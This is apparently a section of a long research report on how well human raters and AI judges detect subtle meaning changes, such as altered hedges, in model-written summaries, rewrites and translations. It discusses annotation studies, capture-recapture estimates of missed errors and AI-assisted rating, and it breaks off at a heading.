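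Every procedure tended to catch errors about the main events. The errors that only some procedures caught often involved small details or slight changes of meaning, such as a wrong pronoun. Newer models also made a larger share of the hard-to-catch errors. All three annotators marked the same sentence in 9 of the 15 flagged summaries by older models, but in only 5 of the 20 by newer ones. The newer models summarised different and longer stories, which may explain part of the difference.

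Incomplete labels also make automatic checkers look better than they are. Subbiah and colleagues compared the best AI checker of the time with the experts on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries passed and the share of unfaithful ones caught. Measured against the annotators' labels, the checker scored 67% and the experts 69%, so a reader could have concluded that the program matched human experts. With the expanded labels, the scores were 65% and 86%. (Part of the experts' gain is built in, because the expanded labels accept everything they flagged.)

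### Added information and distorted information

Raters agree much more about some kinds of error than others. For their DeFacto dataset, Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, asked Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a test to check 2,561 very short news summaries for two kinds of error. Extrinsic errors add information that the source doesn't contain, as when a summary named the programme *Planet Earth II* but the article didn't. Intrinsic errors distort information that the source does contain, as when "may" becomes "will".

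Three workers each checked the same 100 summaries. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.56 on whether a summary contained added information and 0.19 on whether it contained a distortion. A rater can detect an addition by searching the source for a name and not finding it. Detecting a distortion requires finding the right passage and comparing its account of the people and events with the summary's.

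Alpha falls when an error is rare, which could explain part of the gap. Workers reported distortions in 22% of all summaries and additions in 59%. If they caught 88% of each kind of error and wrongly reported it in 12% of the summaries that didn't contain it, alpha would be about 0.55 for additions and 0.37 for distortions. Rarity could therefore account for roughly half of the difference.

It seems more likely that workers often noticed different things than that they noticed the same mistake and put it in different categories. If they had disagreed only about categories, they should have agreed clearly more on whether a summary contained any error at all, but alpha for that question was only 0.53.

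Workers also relied on different parts of the article. Each had to select one source sentence as evidence for the verdict, and their choices matched only 44% of the time. This means little for additions, since no single sentence shows that the added information is missing from the article. For distortions, it could mean that some workers never compared the summary with the passage it distorted.

Adding raters improves agreement, but many may be needed. Kryściński and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Tobias Falke and others in which agreement on factual consistency reached a kappa of 0.75 only with 12 annotations per item. Kryściński's team had tried crowdsourcing, found the labels too unreliable, and labelled 1,434 summary sentences themselves.

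Even with 12 annotations, a majority vote misses the changes that most raters miss. If each rater catches 40% of a given kind of change, a majority vote of 12 independent raters will catch only about 16%.

### Asking whether texts are similar or mean the same

Raters' answers also depend on the question they are asked. Much of the evidence on small word substitutions comes from research on adversarial examples, texts in which a program swaps a few words to make an AI classifier change its answer. The swaps are supposed to preserve the meaning, so researchers ask people whether they do. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), for instance, raters judged each altered sentence as similar to the original, dissimilar or ambiguous.

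*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) argues that people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, even when the meaning has changed. By that standard, "the fever may return" and "the fever will return" are very similar. The paper proposes instead asking raters whether the changes preserve the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and accepting an altered text if its average score is high enough.

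This question is better, but averaging the answers can hide a change that few raters notice. If nine raters miss the change and answer 5, and the tenth notices it and answers 1, the average is 4.6.

Raters seem much more likely to notice a change in meaning when their attention is drawn to the altered word. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) showed Mechanical Turk workers the original word and its replacement, either alone or with a few words of context. For every substitution program tested, the workers tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning. When workers in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared whole texts, they saw relatively little difference between the originals and the altered versions. The two studies used different programs and questions,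 so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the results are consistent with the idea that people can judge a substitution they are shown but have trouble finding one in a longer text.

The second study also included a control in which workers rated the similarity of two identical texts. The researchers suspect that identical versions were harder to recognize with film reviews than with short news items because the reviews were longer. Other rating projects could include identical pairs, since a rater who reports differences between them is also likely to flag harmless rewording.

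### How much models change when they edit

Raters need to catch such changes only if models still make them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. An expert had given feedback on each essay, and the student had then written a second draft. The researchers gave the first draft and the feedback to three AI models with one of five requests, ranging from a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

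One student concluded that the perks of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked for grammar edits, wrote that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, which reverses the comparison in nearly the same words. It also dropped "perhaps" and kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer follows from the reason given. A rater checking only the gist could miss these changes because both versions discuss costs, benefits and readiness.

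Abdulhai and colleagues measured change with embeddings, lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. The students' own revisions shifted their essays' embeddings slightly and in varied directions, while the models' revisions shifted them further and in a common direction. The shift was still considerable when the models were asked only for grammar or minimal edits.

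The embedding distances are limited evidence of changed meaning because embeddings reflect vocabulary and style as well as claims. Rewriting an essay in more formal language could move its embedding a long way without adding any new claims, while deleting one "perhaps" might barely move it. The expert feedback also covered claims and evidence, which may have encouraged the models to change more than grammar. Examples like the reversed comparison show that models did change conclusions, but the embedding distances don't show how often.

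*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) uses a measure tied more closely to content. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers documents from 52 fields, including recipes, subtitles and accounts. A model edits a document, then reverses the edit in a separate session. For example, it splits an accounting ledger into one file per expense category, then merges the files back into date order. If the model made no mistakes, the result should match the original.

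The researchers wrote a separate comparison program for each field. For recipes, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and compares them one by one. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, while rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms leaves the score unchanged. A general-purpose embedding would not reliably reflect that difference.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
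|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

These were the strongest of the 19 models tested, and after 20 edits they lost an average of 25% of the content by this measure. Models released since then probably lose less. GPT-4o, 16 months older than GPT 5.4, scored only 14.7 after 20 edits.

About 80% of the loss came from occasional failures that each lowered the score by at least 10 points. The edits in between were nearly perfect, so someone who checks the first few and finds nothing wrong could easily stop before the first bad one. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a reader can sometimes detect by counting the items in a list. The strongest models mostly left the items in place but made their contents wrong, so the reader has to compare each one with the original.

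Neither study measured how often people notice the changes. In DELEGATE-52, no one reviewed the documents between edits, and the errors behind a 10-point drop in one step might be obvious to an accountant who opened the ledger. In a separate experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who relied heavily on an AI model to write an essay found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote without one found theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. The heavy users had noticed a change in style, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed a reversed comparison.

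### Hedges lost and hedges added

More precise counts exist for hedges, words such as "possibly" and "suggests" that make a claim less certain. Belem and colleagues found that five models changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of scientific findings when asked only to paraphrase them. When the models rewrote the findings as news, the range was 44% to 75%, compared with 24% for news reports that people had written about the same findings. The comparison is loose because the journalists had other goals and more context. Rates for radiology sentences were lower, at 13% to 38%.

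Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased its own output, the share of radiology sentences that were more certain than the original grew from 20% after one round to 40% after five. Instructing models to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but the certainty of about 40% of rewritten scientific findings still changed.

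These rates come from an AI judge. It matched the average opinion of human raters better than a typical individual rater did, but AI judges can also approve rewrites whose meaning has changed.

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested longer clinical documents, averaging 572 words. They linked each expression of uncertainty to the condition it described, such as "possible" to "pneumonia", and checked what happened to it when three models wrote a handoff summary for another clinician or a plain-language version for the patient. Without an instruction to preserve uncertainty, the models kept the original level less than half the time and turned about two in five of the expressions into definite statements. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the automatically extracted pairs and judged only 82% correct, so the exact rates are rough, but errors on that scale couldn't explain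 most of the loss of uncertainty.

The newest models can also make claims too weak. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review. GPT-6-astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted another 8%, often by adding that the results did not establish the conclusion. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and retracted almost none. A rater who has learned to look for inflated claims could easily miss one that has become too weak, because extra caution looks responsible.

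Two PhD students checked GPT-6-astra's retractions against the full papers and found that most had corrected real overstatements. The model had seen only the paragraph and a sentence about its place in the paper. A rater who checks such a retraction for truth rather than faithfulness to the original will accept it.

How much the models changed the meaning depended heavily on the request. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, the models added no more unsupported qualifications than the authors' own paragraphs contained, and they weakened or narrowed 3% to 11% of the claims. This is more reassuring than the result for grammar edits to student essays. Newer models may be better at keeping to a narrow request, although counting altered claims is also a stricter measure of meaning than embedding distance.

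*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) analysed how clinicians changed the hedging in notes drafted by AI software. Among 62,811 sections in which clinicians replaced text, 4,803 gained hedging where the draft had none, and 3,135 lost all their hedging. Clinicians therefore adjusted certainty in both directions, somewhat more often towards caution. Some of the new hedges may belong to observations the clinicians added, rather than being corrections to the draft. The counts also cover only replaced text, so they don't include wrong hedges that clinicians read and left in place.

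## Second readings and side-by-side comparison

A rater who misses a changed word may still catch it on a second reading, or when comparing the text side by side with another version. Translation researchers have tried both methods with professional raters.

### Revising finished marks

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to revise existing MQM marks on news translations from WMT's 2023 contest. Three people marked each document separately. One then revised their own marks, while the other two revised each other's. Raters also revised marks from two AI systems. They could delete, change or add marks, and nobody told them where the existing ones came from. The table shows what they did per 100 existing marks.

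| Whose marks | Languages | Deleted | Altered | Left alone | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | Chinese to English | 11 | 8 | 81 | 30 |
| Their own | English to German | 10 | 6 | 83 | 41 |
| A colleague's | Chinese to English | 25 | 13 | 62 | 59 |
| A colleague's | English to German | 21 | 12 | 67 | 55 |
| An AI system's | Chinese to English | 29 | 23 | 48 | 174 |
| An AI system's | English to German | 25 | 28 | 48 | 202 |

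Raters who revised their own work added about three or four marks for each one they deleted, so the second pass mostly caught errors they had missed. If all the added marks were right, raters had found on the first reading about 75% of the errors they accepted after two readings in translations from Chinese, and 69% in translations into German. When a colleague did the second reading, the first rater had found only 56% and 59% of the final list, respectively. The true detection rates would be lower still if raters missed some errors on both readings.

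However, some of the added marks may be on harmless wording, since people who must submit a revision may add borderline marks to show that they looked. The counts also cover every kind of error, from a misplaced comma to a reversed claim, so they don't show how many subtle meaning changes the second reading caught.

Riley and colleagues also tested whether the revised marks were better or just more numerous. They compared one rater's self-revised marks with marks that the other two raters had produced together, so neither side could agree by copying the other. The F1 score for marked characters rose after revision from 0.31 to 0.37 for Chinese to English and from 0.34 to 0.39 for English to German. Agreement on whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another rose from 53% to 57% for Chinese to English and from 57% to 65% for English to German. Marking more text produces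 more accidental overlap, which could explain part of the rise in F1. The gains were also modest. After two readings on each side, most of the text one side marked still had no matching mark from the other.

### Trust in earlier marks

Someone who revises existing marks might accept them too readily. To test this, Riley and colleagues inserted false marks into one document per language pair. For each false mark, they chose one or two words that none of the three original raters had marked and labelled them a major error of a random type. They added the false marks to the genuine marks of whichever rater had made the most, so that the false ones would stand out less.

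Revisers left 13% of the false marks untouched in Chinese to English and 25% in English to German. They altered another 5% and 4%, respectively, without deleting them. The researchers had expected almost none to remain. A few raters account for much of this. The median rater kept 9% in Chinese to English and 13.5% in English to German, but one rater for German kept 79%. A project could use a similar test to find raters who accept whatever marks they are shown.

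Most raters distinguished false marks from real ones, since they left 62% to 67% of their colleagues' genuine marks alone. But a random word labelled as a major error is easy to dismiss. Raters would probably be more likely to keep a plausible false mark, such as one on a free but faithful translation, just as the freelancers who checked story summaries failed to catch some of GPT-4's mistaken suggestions.

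Revisers might also assume that unmarked text is fine because somebody has already checked it. The results with AI marks are fairly reassuring about this, because raters still looked for errors that the AI systems hadn't marked. Raters working from scratch made 270 marks for every 100 the AI systems made. When they revised the AI systems' marks, they ended up with about 245 for every 100 in translations into English and 277 in translations into German.

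### Estimating what two readers both missed

A second reading is independent only if the rater cannot see the first rater's marks. When two raters work separately, the overlap between their marks gives an estimate of how many errors both missed.

Suppose reader A finds 10 errors, reader B finds 12, and 6 are on both lists. B found 6 of A's 10, which suggests that B catches about 60% of errors. If B's 12 errors are 60% of the total, the total is 20:

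total ≈ (A's errors × B's errors) ÷ shared errors = 10 × 12 ÷ 6 = 20

Between them, the readers found 10 + 12 − 6 = 16 different errors, so they missed about 4.

Biologists call this method capture-recapture and have used it since the 1890s to estimate numbers of fish and birds. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, applied it to researchers searching for relevant papers and worked out how far to trust it when the counts are small. Their estimate of the number missed is

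missed ≈ (A's unshared errors + 1) × (B's unshared errors + 1) ÷ shared errors

and its standard deviation is the square root of

(A's unshared + 1)(B's unshared + 1)(A's total + 1)(B's total + 1) ÷ [shared² × (shared − 1)]

In the example, this gives 5 × 7 ÷ 6, or about 5.8 missed errors, with a standard deviation of 5.3. The readers could easily have missed as few as one error or as many as ten. If they checked ten times as much text and found 100 and 120 errors with 60 in common, the estimate would be 42 missed errors with a standard deviation of 12. The method therefore works better for a whole project than for a single document.

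The formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. If there were another 10 errors that neither reader could detect, the two lists would not change, and the estimate would still be 4 missed errors when the true number was 14. Errors that are merely hard to see also make the estimate too low. The next table assumes that each reader catches 90% of 50 obvious errors and 20% of 50 subtle ones.

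| Errors | Each reader finds | Both find | Estimated total | Estimated missed | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 obvious | 45 | 40.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50 subtle | 10 | 2 | 50 | 32 | 32 |
| All 100 together | 55 | 42.5 | 71 | 4 | 32.5 |

The combined estimate is badly wrong because the many obvious errors on both lists make the readers look more thorough than they are. Estimating obvious and subtle errors separately fixes this on average, but with only 2 shared subtle errors, Webster and Kemp's formula gives about 40 missed errors with a standard deviation of about 50. They consider an estimate that is too low better than none, which seems right if people treat it as a minimum.

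Real inspections show the same bias. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four inspectors, no capture-recapture model was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low.

False alarms instead push the estimate up, because they lengthen the lists, usually without adding to the overlap. If each reader in the first example also flagged four harmless passages, with none in common, the estimated total would rise from 20 to 14 × 16 ÷ 6, or about 37. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which uses the method to count links in a computer-checked proof, gives the exact rule for cases where one list is complete and correct. The estimate then equals the true total divided by the other list's precision, so if 80% of the other reader's marks are right, it is 25% too high. The estimate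 can also rise when two readers mark the same error in different places, since a scorer may count it as two errors.

The English-to-Russian ratings that Popov and colleagues collected show how much the choice of second reader matters. Their professional translators had marked 90% of the errors that WMT's raters marked, but only 65% of those that Yandex's evaluators marked. By the two-reader method, the professionals' 4.66 errors per segment would imply a total of about 5 with WMT's raters as second readers and about 7 with Yandex's evaluators. WMT's raters worked quickly and probably marked mainly conspicuous errors, which the professionals would also find. Yandex's longer lists could also contain more false alarms. Pairs of Yandex evaluators overlapped by 59%. If each catches 59% of errors independently, two together miss 0.41 × 0.41, or about 17%, and more if they tend to miss the same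 errors.

### Two translations side by side

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, compared ordinary MQM with two kinds of side-by-side rating. In side-by-side MQM, raters see two translations of the same text and mark the errors in both. In side-by-side ranking, they only say which translation is better, and whether by a little or a lot. The researchers chose five pairs of systems of similar quality for each of two language pairs. The same three professionals judged each translation using all three methods.

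| | One at a time (MQM) | Side-by-side MQM | Side-by-side ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the better translation (alpha), Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| The same, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

When the same wrong wording appears in both translations, a consistent rater should mark it in both. When raters saw one translation at a time, their marks matched for only 27% of these errors in Chinese to English and 45% in English to German. When they saw the translations side by side, the figures were 68% and 79%. Differences of opinion can hardly explain the low figures for ordinary MQM, because the same person was judging the same words against the same source. Lapses of attention, or raters skipping errors to save time, are better explanations.

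This also helps explain why agreement rose. A rater who marks a shared error in only one translation makes two equally good translations look different. The larger number of ties suggests that side-by-side marking removes many of these false differences. But a rater can remove them without detecting anything new, either by marking the error in both translations or by missing it in both.

The number of errors marked provides little evidence that side-by-side comparison improves detection overall. The average rater marked 10% fewer errors side by side in Chinese to English (2,642 instead of 2,936) and 5% more in English to German (946 instead of 900). One Chinese-to-English rater marked so many errors side by side that the researchers dropped that person's data from their other analyses. Without that rater, the Chinese-to-English average would have fallen further.

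The evidence is better for meaning errors specifically. In Chinese to English, raters marked more major accuracy errors side by side than one at a time. They had previously classed some of these as terminology or style errors. But when the researchers reviewed 50 segments from one system, many of the accuracy errors had no mark at all in ordinary MQM, as one would expect if comparison draws attention to differences in meaning. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers picked the system with the largest increase, and English to German showed no similar shift. The raters also did the ordinary MQM in 2023 and the side-by-side work in 2024, so their habits may have changed in between.

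Consistency improved even for translations that raters had not seen together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese-to-English and from 46% to 64% for English-to-German. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations sharpened raters' standards in general. The one-year gap could have contributed here too.

The researchers estimate that side-by-side ranking costs about a third less than MQM, and it put the Chinese-to-English systems in the same order. However, it leaves no record of errors, and its many ties suggest that it misses small differences in quality.

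### Several translations on one screen

In *Contrastive ESA*, professional translators used a revised version of ESA to rate ten English-to-Japanese translations of the same texts, nine by machine and one by a person. They saw one to four translations on screen at a time. Disagreement in the table is the average gap between two raters' scores for the same translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Disagreement (points) | Errors marked per segment |
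|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 1.6 |

With three translations on screen, raters worked 31% faster and disagreed less, and the paper recommends showing three at a time. Raters presumably saved some of that time by reading the source once for all three translations. But they also marked 21% fewer errors in the same ten translations.

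The smaller disagreement therefore doesn't show that raters detected more errors. When they saw three translations, they also gave higher scores, averaging about 77 instead of 73, and the gap between the best and worst system shrank from 22.4 to 18.7 points. Raters who overlook more errors tend to give more translations similar, high scores, so they disagree by fewer points. This may explain only part of the smaller disagreement, because the paper describes the overall spread of scores as much the same however many translations were on screen.

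The missing marks could also have been false alarms. A rater who sees three translators use the same unusual phrase may rightly conclude that it is acceptable Japanese. Nobody had established which errors the translations contained, so the results don't show whether the raters judged better or missed more errors. Planting known meaning changes in some of the translations would show which happened.

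In a smaller, more encouraging experiment in the same paper, raters saw one translation at a time and used either standard ESA or a revised version with clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a description for each range of scores. With the revised version, raters disagreed less (13.4 points instead of 15.9), marked more errors (3.5 per segment instead of 2.8) and took longer (167 seconds instead of 151). Some of the extra marks may have been on harmless wording, but the increases in marked errors and agreement are consistent with better detection.

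Showing raters many translations at once doesn't necessarily make them mark fewer errors. Both groups that Popov and colleagues recruited saw eight translations at once and marked far more errors than WMT's raters, though they also took much longer. The time that side-by-side comparison saves may be better spent checking each translation against the source.

### When comparison exposes a change and when it hides one

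Suppose the source sentence means "The fever may return", and a rater sees two English translations of it.

| Translation A | Translation B | What the rater can see |
|---|---|---|
| The fever may return. | The fever will return. | A difference exactly where the meaning changed |
| The fever will return. | The fever will return. | No difference |
| A return of the fever is possible. | Patients will find that their temperature goes up again. | Differences almost everywhere |

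In the top row, side-by-side comparison makes the change in meaning much easier to notice. "Will" looks natural on its own, but seeing it next to "may" gives the rater a reason to check the source. That check is necessary because the comparison shows only that the translations conflict, not which one is wrong. A rater who decides by instinct may prefer "will" because it sounds clearer.

In the middle row, both translations contain the error, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. The match may even reassure the rater, who could take it as a sign that two translators read the source the same way. Two outputs from the same model are especially likely to share an error. A third version with "may" would reveal the conflict, but the rater might then suspect that version because it differs from the other two, even though it is correct.

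In the bottom row, the change from "possible" to "will" is one of many differences, and most of the others are harmless. The rater has to work out what each sentence claims, much as they would without a second version. Comparison still helps a little because it gives the rater another reading of the source, but the rater can no longer find the changed word just by looking for differences.

This suggests that side-by-side rating should help most when translations are similar but don't share their errors. The available data fit this only loosely. In Song and colleagues' English-to-German results, side-by-side MQM raised agreement by 0.14 for pairs of systems with similar wording and by 0.07 for less similar pairs. In Chinese to English, the gain was 0.02 for similar pairs and zero for less similar ones. Each group had two pairs of systems, so these differences could easily be due to chance.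 Song and colleagues see no clear relationship between similarity and agreement.

*Contrastive ESA* tested whether the same translation scored lower when its neighbours on the screen resembled it, as it should if finding an error in one translation helps raters find the same error in the next. The effect was very small, ranging from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 1.1. Similar neighbours might expose some errors and hide others, leaving the average score about the same. Showing a better translation alongside also made little difference, lowering the score by about half a point on average.

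Detection also depends on what raters are asked to look for. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, built English-to-Korean documents by combining segments from different systems, so that names, terms and levels of politeness could change from one paragraph to the next. Ten professional translators used ESA to mark errors in these and in ordinary documents, one document at a time. They marked almost the same number of errors in both (2.37 and 2.31 per segment) and gave the mixed documents slightly higher scores. But when three raters compared a mixed and an ordinary version of the same passage side by side and had to say which read like the work of a single translator, they chose the ordinary version in 87% of trials.

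Kim and colleagues conclude that raters could perceive the inconsistency but had no way to record it in ESA. The 87% can't be attributed to comparison alone, because the question changed along with the display. For subtle meaning changes, a project could likewise ask which version is more faithful to the source instead of which is better. When both versions contain the same error, though, choosing either one leaves it unrecorded, as happens with the pairwise choices that developers collect to train models. Raters can catch such errors only by checking the source even where the versions agree.

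## AI models as assistants to raters and as replacements

Checking every sentence of an output against its source takes people a long time, so many projects give some or all of the work to an AI model. The model can mark possible errors for a person to revise, find evidence for a person to weigh, or replace the rater completely. Raters who work with the model may stop checking what it seems to have checked already, and when the model works alone, no person catches the errors it misses.

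### AI marks errors and a person revises them

Kocmi and colleagues had already made ESA 32% faster than MQM by dropping error types. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) tried to save more time by having GPT-4 mark the errors first. They gave 21 professional translators English-to-German translations from WMT's 2023 contest that GPT-4 had marked. The translators deleted, changed or added marks and then scored each segment themselves. The researchers chose an AI system that tends to mark too much because deleting a false mark takes less time than finding an error from scratch.

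| | ESA without AI | ESA with AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Correlation between two raters' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between one rater's scores two months apart | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Planted damage that raters marked | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged version scored below the original | 86% | 76% |

Time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, mainly because the AI supplied most of the marks. It had marked 1.51 errors per segment before anyone revised them. (Dividing 58 seconds per segment by 0.45 marks per segment gives 129 seconds per mark, so the 71 was presumably averaged differently.) Time per segment, a better guide to cost, fell by only 10%.

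Many of the additional marks were probably on real errors, since WMT's original raters had marked far more errors in these translations than the unaided ESA raters did. The aided scores also correlated better with the MQM scores of the WMT raters, who had worked without these AI marks.

The higher agreement is weaker evidence, because two raters who see the same highlighted words will tend to deduct points for the same errors and may also overlook the same errors where the AI marked nothing. About 2,000 aided ratings gave system rankings as stable as those from 2,500 unaided ratings. But this stability measures how well a sample of ratings reproduces the ranking from the full set of the same ratings. GPT-4's marks alone did very well on that measure because one program applies the same tendencies throughout.

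To see whether raters relied too much on the AI, the researchers repeated the ESA study's test with random words, making sure that the AI's marks didn't cover the damage. Aided raters marked the damage more often than unaided raters, but they were less likely to give the damaged version a lower score. The AI's marks may have lowered the scores of the undamaged versions too, leaving less room for the damaged versions to score lower. These results don't clearly show whether AI help made raters more or less alert.

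After seeing the AI leave damage unmarked in one document, raters accepted 73% of its marks in the next, down from 84% in the document just before the failure. They also made as many edits late in the task as at the start, so they didn't gradually start accepting everything. But an unmarked change as subtle as "may" to "will" doesn't make raters more careful the way an obvious failure does. The overall number of marks also stayed close to the AI's, whereas raters who revised machine-made MQM marks had more than doubled the number.

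The AI marked no errors in 24% of segments, and raters added none to 88% of those. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI misses little, although raters may also read less carefully when nothing is highlighted. They calculate that skipping the segments without AI-marked errors would save almost a quarter of the budget and change the order of only one pair of systems. That may be acceptable for ranking systems, but it is unsuitable for finding subtle meaning changes, because nobody would check the skipped segments for changes the AI had missed.

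The choice of AI model can also bias the ranking. A GPT-4 translation system ranked first under both GPT-4's marks and the aided raters' scores. The researchers see this as a weakness of their method and suggest combining marks from two different models.

### AI finds evidence and a person decides

An AI model can help a rater by finding relevant material rather than by marking errors. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's AI model. Raters from the online platform Prolific used web searches to judge whether each sentence was accurate. Unlike raters who check a rewrite against its source, they first had to find something to compare the sentence with.

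The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that reached that verdict.

| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| A single rater | 75.1% |
| A majority of several raters | 80.6% |
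| The AI | 87.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise a majority of raters | 89.3% |
| The same split, with raters who saw the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

In the split, people decided the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, while a majority of unaided raters was right on 71.3%. Giving these sentences to people therefore led to about 30 more correct decisions. A split like this works only if the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy well and people do better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence is low.

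Even the best arrangement got about 167 sentences wrong. The reported percentages imply that the AI decided about 125 of these alone because its confidence was above the threshold. Helping raters judge the uncertain sentences can't correct these confident mistakes. It also wouldn't catch a subtle meaning change, such as a changed qualifier, if the AI confidently approved it.

### Why showing the verdict caused over-reliance

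Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help, using a separate group of about 72 raters for each. The most effective kind showed raters search results and selected quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. On the 280 uncertain sentences, it raised single raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, while search results alone did not improve accuracy significantly. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters with this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference small enough to be chance.

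When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right on 86% of the sentences it had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than unaided raters on those it had misjudged. The AI misjudged about 40% of these 280 sentences, so a loss of about 22 points on those would cancel a gain of 15 points on the rest. Overall accuracy did not significantly improve, so the harm seems to have offset much of the benefit.

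The likely reason is that raters can easily complete the task by agreeing with a finished argument, without reading the quotations or forming an opinion. When they see only quotations, they still have to decide for themselves. Quotations can also be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

Raters were warned that the AI's verdict could be wrong, and some versions also displayed its confidence, which was at most 62% for these sentences. Raters who saw the verdict with its confidence still relied on the verdict too much. Showing opposing arguments for "accurate" and "inaccurate" avoided this harm but didn't improve accuracy either, perhaps because raters ignored the long text.

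### Practice changed the benefit

In a later round of experiments with the same pool of raters, the accuracy of single raters without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the AI's evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and showing them its reasoning, verdict and confidence as well significantly lowered it. With practice, the raters may have become good at finding evidence themselves, so the AI's help added little but could still mislead them.

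Practice may also account for some of the 91.3% result. The evidence-aided raters in that comparison worked later than the unaided ones and could include people from earlier rounds. The four-point gain for single raters is more reliable evidence because the researchers ran those experiments at the same time with separate groups.

Splitting the work by confidence remained useful, reaching 90.3% with practised raters and no AI help. However, the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the advantage could be smaller on new ones. (A range of thresholds worked, which makes it unlikely that the whole gain came from this choice.)

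For a summary or rewrite, the equivalent help would be to show the relevant source passage beside each output sentence, without a verdict. Kaliutau similarly recommends keeping the original wording next to an edited sentence when its exact commitment matters. This should help most with changed qualifiers, which the rater could see directly, but it could backfire with omissions. If the model shows the source sentence that allows staff to park but not the later exception for Sundays, the rater may approve the summary more confidently than they would have without the help.

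### AI judges and rewritten text

In November 2026 Kaliutau tested how well four AI models, working without human raters, could judge whether a new version of a passage preserved the original's meaning. The audit used 80 short passages, each with one planted change: 40 of modality, 29 of frequency or quantity, and 11 of precision.

The judges first assessed the original passage with only the planted change. They then assessed a version in which Gemma 4 31B, one of the four judges, had reworded everything except the altered sentence. Finally, they assessed the same reworded version using a short checklist. Every version contained the same altered sentence, so a judge that rejected the first version should also have rejected the reworded one. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the passage.

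| Judge | Only the planted change | Surrounding text rewritten | Rewritten, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Among passages with a usable answer in both conditions, rewriting raised false approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points. No judge approved the bare edit of a passage but rejected the rewrite. People probably have similar difficulty with rewritten passages.

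A judge can also notice a change but approve it by applying too loose a standard. In one passage, "we often mistake familiarity for understanding" became "we always mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected the edit alone but approved it in a rewritten passage, explaining that the "minor" shift from "often" to "always" left the overall meaning intact. In 26 of the 166 false approvals of rewritten passages, the judge's explanation contained the key words from both the original and the edit. The judge may have used the words for another purpose in some of these, and the other 140 explanations don't show whether it noticed the change.

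### What the checklist can and can't fix

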